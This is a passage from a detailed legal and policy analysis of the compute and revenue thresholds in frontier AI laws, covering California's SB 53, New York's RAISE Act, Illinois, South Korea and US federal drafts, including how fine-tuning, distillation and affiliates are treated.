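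Suppose an insurance company with 20 billion dollars of revenue takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on its own documents using another 10^21, which would take a single A100 chip about five weeks at full speed. On the broad reading, the insurer is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. On the narrow reading, it has no duties because it has used only one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

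Curl gives the similar example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily tell whether the total passed 10^26 FLOP.

The narrow reading has the opposite weakness. If one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 6 × 10^25, the resulting model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Harvey, which makes legal software, could offer near-frontier models this way with little oversight.

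Other parts of the Act favour the narrow reading. In its findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and under section 22757.14 the definition is meant to cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. An insurer adapting a published model hardly fits that description. But a cautious company with many fine-tuned models may still prefer to assume the broad reading, since no court or state agency appears to have ruled on the question.

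As a compromise, Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute but limiting the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change, but the Act only lets the Department recommend it. The test now depends on numbers, and the compromise would add a judgement about a company's business.

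A numerical rule for fine-tuning would be simpler to apply. SB 1047 set the limit at 3 × 10^25 operations in the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. The Commission's guidelines set it at one third of the original model's compute. The insurer would use far less compute than either limit.

A distilled model normally has its own parameters, so it's hard to call it a modification of the stronger model, or teacher, that it learned from. Curl warns that a developer could avoid the Act by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model below the threshold, and suggests that the Department may need to count the teacher's compute too.

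When a developer trains its own teacher model, the gap is smaller than Curl suggests. Training a teacher with more than 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeds 500 million dollars, its safety framework must cover the teacher even if it never releases that model. Only the distilled model is left out, so the company could sell it without publishing a transparency report. But a company that distils someone else's model may have no duties, because it has never trained a model above the threshold.

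### The revenue test

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer can't become a large developer through its own sales partway through a year. For example, a start-up might have 300 million dollars of revenue in 2026, train its first model past 10^26 operations in March 2027, and have 2 billion dollars of revenue in 2027. It would have only the basic duties in 2027, because the test would still use its 2026 revenue. The heavier duties would begin on 1 January 2028, when the test starts using its 2027 revenue.

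If the start-up's revenue comes in evenly, it passes 500 million dollars around the beginning of April 2027, about nine months before those duties apply. During that time it can release several frontier models without publishing a safety framework. The delay also gives it early warning and some months to write one. The same delay applies when revenue falls. A developer that earns 600 million dollars in 2027 and 400 million in 2028 remains large until 1 January 2029.

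The 500 million dollar threshold applies to gross revenue, meaning income before costs, including income unrelated to AI. The Act doesn't limit this revenue to sales in California or adjust the threshold for inflation. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that has raised 10 billion dollars and sells nothing can train a model with 10^27 operations and still have only the basic duties. This fits poorly with section 22757.14, which describes the upper tier as intended for "well-resourced" developers, because a company that can pay for such a training run could also afford to write a safety framework.

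### Affiliates

The 500 million dollar revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. This includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. If a retail group with 30 billion dollars of revenue owns an AI laboratory that earns 40 million, the laboratory counts as large as soon as it becomes a frontier developer. A frontier developer with 200 million dollars of revenue is also large if a sister company earns 350 million, because together they earn 550 million.

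The rule stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. Whether a company is an affiliate depends on control, which the Act doesn't define by a percentage of shares. An investor that owned 15% of a laboratory but could not direct its decisions would probably not be an affiliate, even if it had invested billions and supplied all the chips.

The definition is less clear about acquisitions. Suppose a company with 10 billion dollars of revenue in 2026 buys a frontier developer in June 2027. If the definition counts the previous year's revenue of the developer's current affiliates, the developer becomes large on the day of the purchase. If it counts only companies that were already affiliates in 2026, the developer becomes large in January 2028. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the developer has the larger group's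 resources from June.

The affiliate rule applies to revenue, not compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25, the rule does not add the two amounts. Whether the sister company becomes a frontier developer again depends on how the counting clause is read. California therefore has a practical reason to prefer the broad reading, at least within a corporate group.

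### How the thresholds changed before the bill passed

Amendments in the last weeks before the bill passed raised its revenue threshold and changed how its scope would be updated. The July 2025 version set the threshold at 100 million dollars. It also let the Attorney General change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

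Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to 500 million dollars, divided the duties into two tiers, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. A frontier developer with 300 million dollars of revenue therefore moved from the full set of duties to the basic set. The committee wrote in its September analysis that the bill's supporters had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it, while Anthropic supported it. The committee gave no calculation for the 500 million figure and said only that the tiers would place the stricter duties on developers with more resources.

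The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let a state board update the bill's scope by regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had advised legislators to provide ways to update the numbers and to replace the measures themselves. SB 53 partly follows the second piece of advice, because the Department may recommend replacing compute or revenue with a test based on capabilities or another measure, but it can't put its recommendations into effect.

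This choice is defensible because moving a threshold decides which companies have legal duties, and elected legislators are accountable for that decision in a way that an agency is not. It also protects developers from sudden changes. But it makes the threshold slower to update, in a field where the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year.

### The yearly review under section 22757.14

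The Department of Technology must assess recent developments and make recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider each of the three definitions separately. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources.

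The Act requires the Department to take into account, among other things, similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance on catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department "shall align" its recommendation with that definition as far as this is consistent with the Act's purposes. It only has to consider an international threshold. The duty to align binds only the Department, so the Legislature can still keep a different number.

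The Department must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Under the remaining criteria, a developer should be able to tell before training, if possible, whether the Act covers it, and the test should be simple and open to checking by outsiders. A compute threshold suits the first criterion because developers plan their training runs in advance. Outsiders can easily check the revenue of listed companies, which publish their accounts. A capability test would be more complex and harder to apply before training, so the criteria favour keeping numerical thresholds, although the Department may propose something else.

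There are arguments for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold misses newer models that reach the same capability with less compute, while still covering older, inefficient ones. The Reason Foundation estimates that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in May 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 in September 2028. The threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering models with that capability.

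Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives an example of the same problem. DeepSeek's models were below the threshold in October 2025, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them much easier to hijack (turn against their users) or jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Growth in compute is a reason to raise the compute threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns that more developers could come under the Act as computing technology improves and investment continues. Another law-firm note on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The Act gives some support to raising the threshold, because it requires the Department to keep the definition focused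 on models at the frontier. But the Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. Anyone recommending a higher threshold would have to explain why the models it would exempt were no longer a concern.

The first report had apparently not come out by early December 2026. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and lists no filing. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions and promised to review those it received before 1 June 2026.

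If the Legislature passed a bill in 2027 based on the first report, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report's deadline. The Legislature can also change the definitions without waiting for the Department's recommendations, or ignore them.

### Proposals on scope in 2026

The state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 2026) could change the Act's scope much more than a new threshold figure would. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared it after an executive order by Governor Newsom, separately from the yearly review of the definitions. The Governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and mentions no compute or revenue threshold.

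Taken literally, the recommendation would extend state rules to a company with ten employees and a small model. But "all AI companies" may just be a press office's shorthand for the companies SB 53 already covers, because the same release also refers to independent oversight of "powerful" models. A bill would have to define "powerful" or "all AI companies", and the existing thresholds would be the obvious starting point. Until the Legislature acts, the recommendation does not change who is covered.

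*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's implementation led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". That wording concerns what covered developers must do and does not imply a change to either threshold.

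## New York's RAISE Act: from a training-cost test to a revenue test

New York has enacted two versions of its frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025, on condition that the Legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That version set thresholds for a model's training compute and the cost of that compute. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text and adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars of revenue.

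The second version applies from 1 January 2027. The first was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, so its cost test seems to have been formally in force for eight days. Articles written between the two signatures may analyse a revenue test that had been agreed but not yet enacted. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for example, does this but notes that the statute "as literally enacted" still used compute costs.

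### The two versions side by side

The first version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or S6953-B. The second is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, or S8828. Its companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or A9449, has the same definitions.

| | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
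|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | any AI model | foundation models only |
| Training compute | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Cost of that compute | more than $100 million | no test |
| Distilled models | frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million | no special rule |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | those that spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
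| Other developers above 10^26 | no duties | basic duties |
| Unfinished training runs | not mentioned | developer qualifies once training starts |

The new definitions are nearly identical to California's. They include the same clause on counting later training stages, which the first version lacked. Like SB 53, the codified text (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026) therefore doesn't settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original.

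Limiting the law to foundation models excluded some large specialised models. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of 200 million dollars would have been a frontier model under the first version, but it isn't one now.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of large frontier developers. This is true of companies that spend heavily and earn little. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $150 million on a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It would have had every duty in the Act under the first version, but under the amended version it has only the basic ones, and the Attorney General can't seek civil penalties from it.

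But the amendment also brought in developers that the first version left out. A company with $5 billion in revenue that trained the same model for $90 million would have had no duties under the cost test but has all of them under the revenue test.

### What 10^26 operations cost

S6953-B defined "compute cost" as the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training started. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used the same prices as one that rented them. Because the prices were those at the start of training, a developer could also calculate the cost before committing to the run.

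Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and rents for 2 dollars an hour. The calculation is then:

operations per chip-hour = 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

compute cost ≈ 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations at these prices would have met both tests. If the rental price had fallen below $1.44 an hour, the same run would have cost less than $100 million, and the law would not have covered the model.

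| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Compute needed to meet both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

A model had to meet both tests to be covered, so the harder one set the real threshold. Falling prices would have raised that threshold without a vote in the Legislature. The compute test would have kept it from dropping below 10^26 operations if prices rose. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, the cost in this example falls from $139 million to $100 million in about eleven months. After four years, a model would need about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

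The cost test would still have covered frontier developers, because their training runs grow faster than compute prices fall. But it would have exempted companies that reach 10^26 operations later, at lower cost. That is reasonable if the purpose is to spare developers with small budgets, but harder to defend if the purpose is to control dangerous models, because a lower training cost doesn't make a model safer.

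The result also depends on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer that gets 6 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip pays about $93 million for 10^26 operations, while one that gets 3 × 10^14 pays about $185 million. The training-cost test would have covered only the second, although both used the same amount of compute.

The bill left the developer to assess prices "reasonably" and did not specify which chips to price, or whether to use hourly rates or the lower rates for long contracts. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of this size would cost about 70 million dollars, which is half the figure in this example and below the 100 million dollar threshold. The revenue test avoids these problems because most large companies already calculate their revenue every year for other purposes.

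### What the distillation clause would have caught

Under S6953-B, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the model it learned from met both main tests and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier Senate print of the bill set no minimum compute cost for distilled models, so a student who distilled a frontier model on a few rented chips could have produced a "frontier model". At the prices in the example above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the main threshold.

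The definition had several limits:

- The distilled model had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's.
- The training had to use a supervised learning technique, in which a model learns from example answers. A developer that instead used the teacher to grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause didn't apply.
- The teacher had to meet the main definition itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model was outside the clause.

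The definition of a large developer limited the clause much more. In the first version, only large developers had duties, and a company had to have spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for frontier models to count as one. A single frontier model trained in the ordinary way already cost that much. But if a company only distilled, and spent 6 million dollars distilling a competitor's model, it had trained a frontier model and still had no duties. It would have needed 17 models at that cost to become a large developer.

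The clause would therefore mostly have covered smaller models that leading developers distilled from their own large ones. A developer that spent $139 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling a smaller one from it would have needed a safety protocol for both before deploying them.

The final law does not replace the clause. As in California, it covers a distilled model only if the model's own training passes 10^26 operations. The first version also mostly missed companies that distil their competitors' models, so the amendment did little to reduce control over them.

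Under S6953-B, a company that bought all the intellectual property rights to a frontier model would have replaced the seller as the large developer. The final definitions apply to whoever trained the model, so a buyer that has never trained a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer by buying one. A large frontier developer must still update its filing with the state when ownership of a model changes.

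### Who is exempt

The first version excluded accredited colleges and universities from the definition of a large developer to the extent that they did academic research. The final version keeps an exemption for academic research on AI models, but only for accredited institutions in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium of New York universities.

The change could affect universities outside New York. If a private university in Massachusetts with $4 billion in annual revenue trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it to users in New York, it would be a large frontier developer. Columbia University, in New York City, would be exempt if it did the same for research. The exemption has little practical effect for now because few universities could afford such a run at the costs in the example above.

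The law also excludes government bodies, because it defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. It has no general exemption for non-profits or for developers that publish their models' parameters.

Both versions apply only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, a condition that California's definitions lack. The difference is small in practice. Crowell & Moring conclude that any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states is subject to that state's law. However, a Texas company that used a model only in its Texas offices would probably be outside New York's law but could still meet California's definitions.

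Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and pay a share of the office's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The office must publish a list of developers that have filed, which won't include companies that believe they are below the thresholds. California has no equivalent, so this list will let outsiders check for the first time which companies accept that they are above a state's thresholds.

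The Act penalizes anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure but, through a drafting slip, never defines that term. The most sensible reading is a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer, since only those developers have to file disclosures.

### How New York can change its thresholds

Only the Legislature can change the thresholds. The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking authority broad. But the Act gives DIGIT no express power over the definitions, and a rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^25 would contradict the statute.

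DIGIT can probably clarify how to apply the numerical thresholds. It could adopt a rule on whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, or on whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must include the original developer's compute. This power would give New York an advantage over California, where the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. If DIGIT adopts such rules, the two states could apply the same wording differently.

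From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must also send the Governor and leaders in both chambers of the Legislature a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the Act. This procedure is looser than California's yearly review of each definition, because DIGIT could publish a report every year without discussing the 10^26 figure.

DIGIT may accept a federal standard for reporting safety incidents in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. This would change how developers report incidents but not which developers the Act covers.

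The office hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Reviewing a compute threshold properly requires estimates of how much compute current models used and what they can do, which would be a large task for such a small, new office.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls for a legal definition that changes with the technology, and warns that an overly broad one imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. New York's definition changes only when legislators amend it. They acted quickly once, replacing the whole Act about three months after the Governor signed it, but they had already agreed on the changes.

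### A proposal to bring back a spending test

A new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would measure spending again. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original Act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it in late October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. The bill is meant to close a potential gap, since well-funded companies that haven't yet released public products may fall below the revenue threshold.

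The 2025 test, which New York abandoned, measured the cost of a single training run, so the same model could fall below the threshold as computing got cheaper. The 2026 proposal adds up a company's spending over three years. Cheaper chips would move a company below the threshold only if its total spending fell, and leading developers have tended to use cheaper computing to train larger models. However, the state would need to define which spending counts. Salaries, failed experiments and data centres used for both training and serving customers could each change the total substantially.

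A revenue test misses laboratories funded by investment rather than revenue, while a high spending threshold misses profitable companies that train models efficiently. Legislators could cover both groups by applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer that met either test.

### Illinois and the spread of California's numbers

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses the same two thresholds. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives them as more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. McDermott mentions only large frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring describe obligations on frontier developers in general, as in California. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties, including independent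 audits, start a year later.

In the text that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate exactly as New York does, but takes its definition of artificial intelligence from another state law, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. If legislators amended that definition to deal with cloned voices, they would also change the frontier AI law. This is unlikely to affect who is covered, since any plausible definition of artificial intelligence includes a model trained with 10^26 operations.

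Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating AI, so Chicago can't add its own threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

It is less clear how Illinois will review its thresholds. SB 315 does not appear to let any agency change them, so a new number would require another act of the General Assembly. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 3312, would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to recommend updates to the definitions, but the Senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026.

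Hochul gave two reasons for following California. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the first version imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She also wanted the two states to create a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. Danny Tobey, a partner at DLA Piper, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the two laws might become a de facto federal standard.

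Federal pressure probably made a common standard more attractive. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed the Act, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Spangler reports that the White House has since complained of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". States with identical thresholds can answer at least part of that complaint.

The shared thresholds benefit developers most, because one compute count and one revenue figure largely determine their status in all three states. New York also gained a lower tier of duties that applies regardless of a model's training cost. In return, it gave up the distillation clause and its hold on well-funded laboratories with little revenue.

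New York and Illinois also copied the weaknesses of California's text, so three legislatures would now have to correct them separately. A change to one state's threshold also does not change the others. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 after its first yearly review, a developer whose largest model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train would be covered there but not in New York or Illinois.

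## National thresholds outside the EU: South Korea's decree and the US federal drafts

California, New York and Illinois have the only American frontier AI laws, but the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so an American treaty threshold would have to be federal. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute by early December 2026, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) links the burst of state legislation to the absence of binding federal law. Two members of Congress and one AI company have drafted texts with different thresholds. South Korea already has a national threshold in force.

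### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring, and "high-performance" AI. Only the last category depends on training compute. Article 32 requires operators of high-performance systems to manage risks and protect users throughout each system's life. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called this a world first. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

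The law firm Cooley (2026), citing the Ministry of Science and ICT's legislative notice for the decree, puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more of cumulative training compute. The ministry chose the figure partly because it was the American standard. By then President Trump had revoked the federal order that introduced it, and the figure remained in US law only at the state level.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but the word "cumulative" in the ministry's notice shows that the figure is a total.

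Compute may not be the only test. Before the law took effect, the ministry drafted a notice on safety duties. The law firm Baker Botts describes this notice as combining the compute threshold with additional risk-based criteria, but in the same commentary it also refers to systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". If a system must meet both the compute threshold and the risk criteria, one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could fall outside the rules because it poses little risk. If either is enough, the ministry could cover a system trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, much as the European Commission can designate a model. Cooley's description of 10^26 as a minimum favours the first reading.

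The safety duties appear to have no revenue test, so they would apply to a small company as soon as its system qualified. They also apply to AI systems, whereas the EU and American thresholds apply to models. A product may combine several models, and it isn't obvious whether their training compute should be added together. A product with two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would be over the threshold if their compute is added together and under it if only the largest model counts.

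Some existing systems would qualify on compute alone. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP worldwide. But the ministry does not appear to have published a list of high-performance systems or named any system that meets all its criteria.

South Korea uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in the country, who handles compliance filings and inspections, as AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* explains. A company needs to meet only one of the commonly cited tests: total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly 700 million dollars) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of 1 million daily users in South Korea over the previous three months. A foreign company whose chatbot averages 2 million daily users there would therefore need a representative, but it would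 have no high-performance duties if its model took only 10^24 operations to train.

South Korea's government can change the compute threshold without a vote in the National Assembly, because the figure is set in rules below the Act. According to Baker Botts, the decree ranks below the Act, and ministry notices and non-binding guidelines rank below the decree. Changing the figure this way is probably faster than passing an EU delegated act, and much faster than passing new legislation in the American states.

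### A federal order without a number

In the days before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It set up voluntary reviews of new models by federal agencies, according to Mollenkamp in CQ Roll Call. The order contains no compute threshold. Crowell & Moring report that it lets the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decide how much training compute brings a model within the programme.

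Even if the director chose a number, it would not work like the thresholds in the state laws, because a developer above it could decline the review. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. A binding federal threshold would require an act of Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

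The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds a revenue test for both tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" must have had gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, of more than 50 million dollars in the previous calendar year, and a "large frontier developer" more than 500 million.

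The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the lower revenue test departs from the state laws. A laboratory with 30 million dollars of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has the basic duties under those laws but would have none under the June draft.

The June draft also changes how to count compute for modified models. It counts only modifications that "the developer of such model applies to such model", while California's wording leaves unclear how to count fine-tuning of someone else's model. Under the draft, an insurer that fine-tunes a published model would have a stronger argument that it isn't a frontier developer, though its version might still be treated as a new model.

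Under the draft, no official could change the thresholds, including the 10^26 figure. The Commerce Secretary could make regulations on many other points, including what counts as a substantial modification. From 1 January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would send Congress yearly recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The director would have to consider thresholds in international guidance on catastrophic risk, and whether a company can tell if the law applies to it.

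These provisions would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law on 1 October 2026, the director would have produced reports in January 2028 and January 2029, and the thresholds would have expired in October 2029, leaving Congress little time to act on either report.

For the same three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies much more widely than the federal duties. A state could not regulate the development of a model trained with 10^24 operations, although no federal duty would apply to it. The laboratory with 30 million dollars of revenue would also be freed from at least some of its state duties without taking on federal ones. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment, so California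 might argue that it could still require its transparency report, which is due when a developer releases a model.

Preemption was the most contentious part of the draft. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea, according to Mollenkamp, and Dunne notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier preemption measure from a budget bill. The draft remained a discussion text, and its sponsors turned its frontier AI provisions into a separate bill the following month.

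### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of the June draft. The sponsors kept the draft's compute threshold but rewrote almost everything else about its scope.

In the posted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the threshold appears as "10✖26", evidently a typesetting slip. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it as 10^26. The bill has three tiers:

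- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The revenue test from June is gone.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than 50 million dollars of revenue and at least 1 billion dollars of AI development spending over the previous 36 months.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than 5 billion dollars of revenue and at least 10 billion dollars of such spending over the same period.

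Both upper tiers include affiliates and require a company to meet both the revenue and spending tests. Spending will usually determine a company's tier, since few companies can spend 1 billion dollars on AI in three years while earning less than 50 million. The exceptions are laboratories funded by investment. One that had spent 4 billion dollars and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. California's revenue test leaves a similar but larger gap.

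The bill counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts. Researchers' salaries and the cost of failed experiments would therefore probably count. Computing that only serves customers probably would not, so a company that uses the same data centre for training and for its chatbot would have to divide the cost.

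A developer would check its status on the first day of every month. If its three-year spending passed 1 billion dollars on 10 May 2028 and it already had enough revenue, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 June. If the Act had been in force for at least a year by then, the developer would have 90 days to publish its safety framework. California's calendar-year test can give a growing developer much longer before such duties apply.

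The bill's definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas California's also covers direct control. Under a literal reading, a retail group would have to count the group's revenue if it owned its AI laboratory through a holding company, but not if it owned the laboratory directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might well read the clause more broadly. The bill also returns to California's wording on "a preceding foundation model", which brings back the uncertainty about fine-tuning that the June draft had reduced.

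One part of the bill can cover distilled models that don't meet any compute threshold. If a frontier model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting it. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This could include a copy trained with 10^23 operations, which none of the state laws would cover.

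An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the conclusion. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation.

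Two of the listed factors, inflation and cheaper computing, are reasons to raise the thresholds. Another, better algorithms, is a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to do. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the only remedy would be to ask Congress for a new law.

The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, although "new" could be read as protecting laws already in force. Like the June version, the clause is not limited to models above 10^26 FLOP, so a state could not impose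 similar duties on models below the federal threshold. If the bill passed, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with the federal definitions, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no apparent action since July. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

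### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over 10^25

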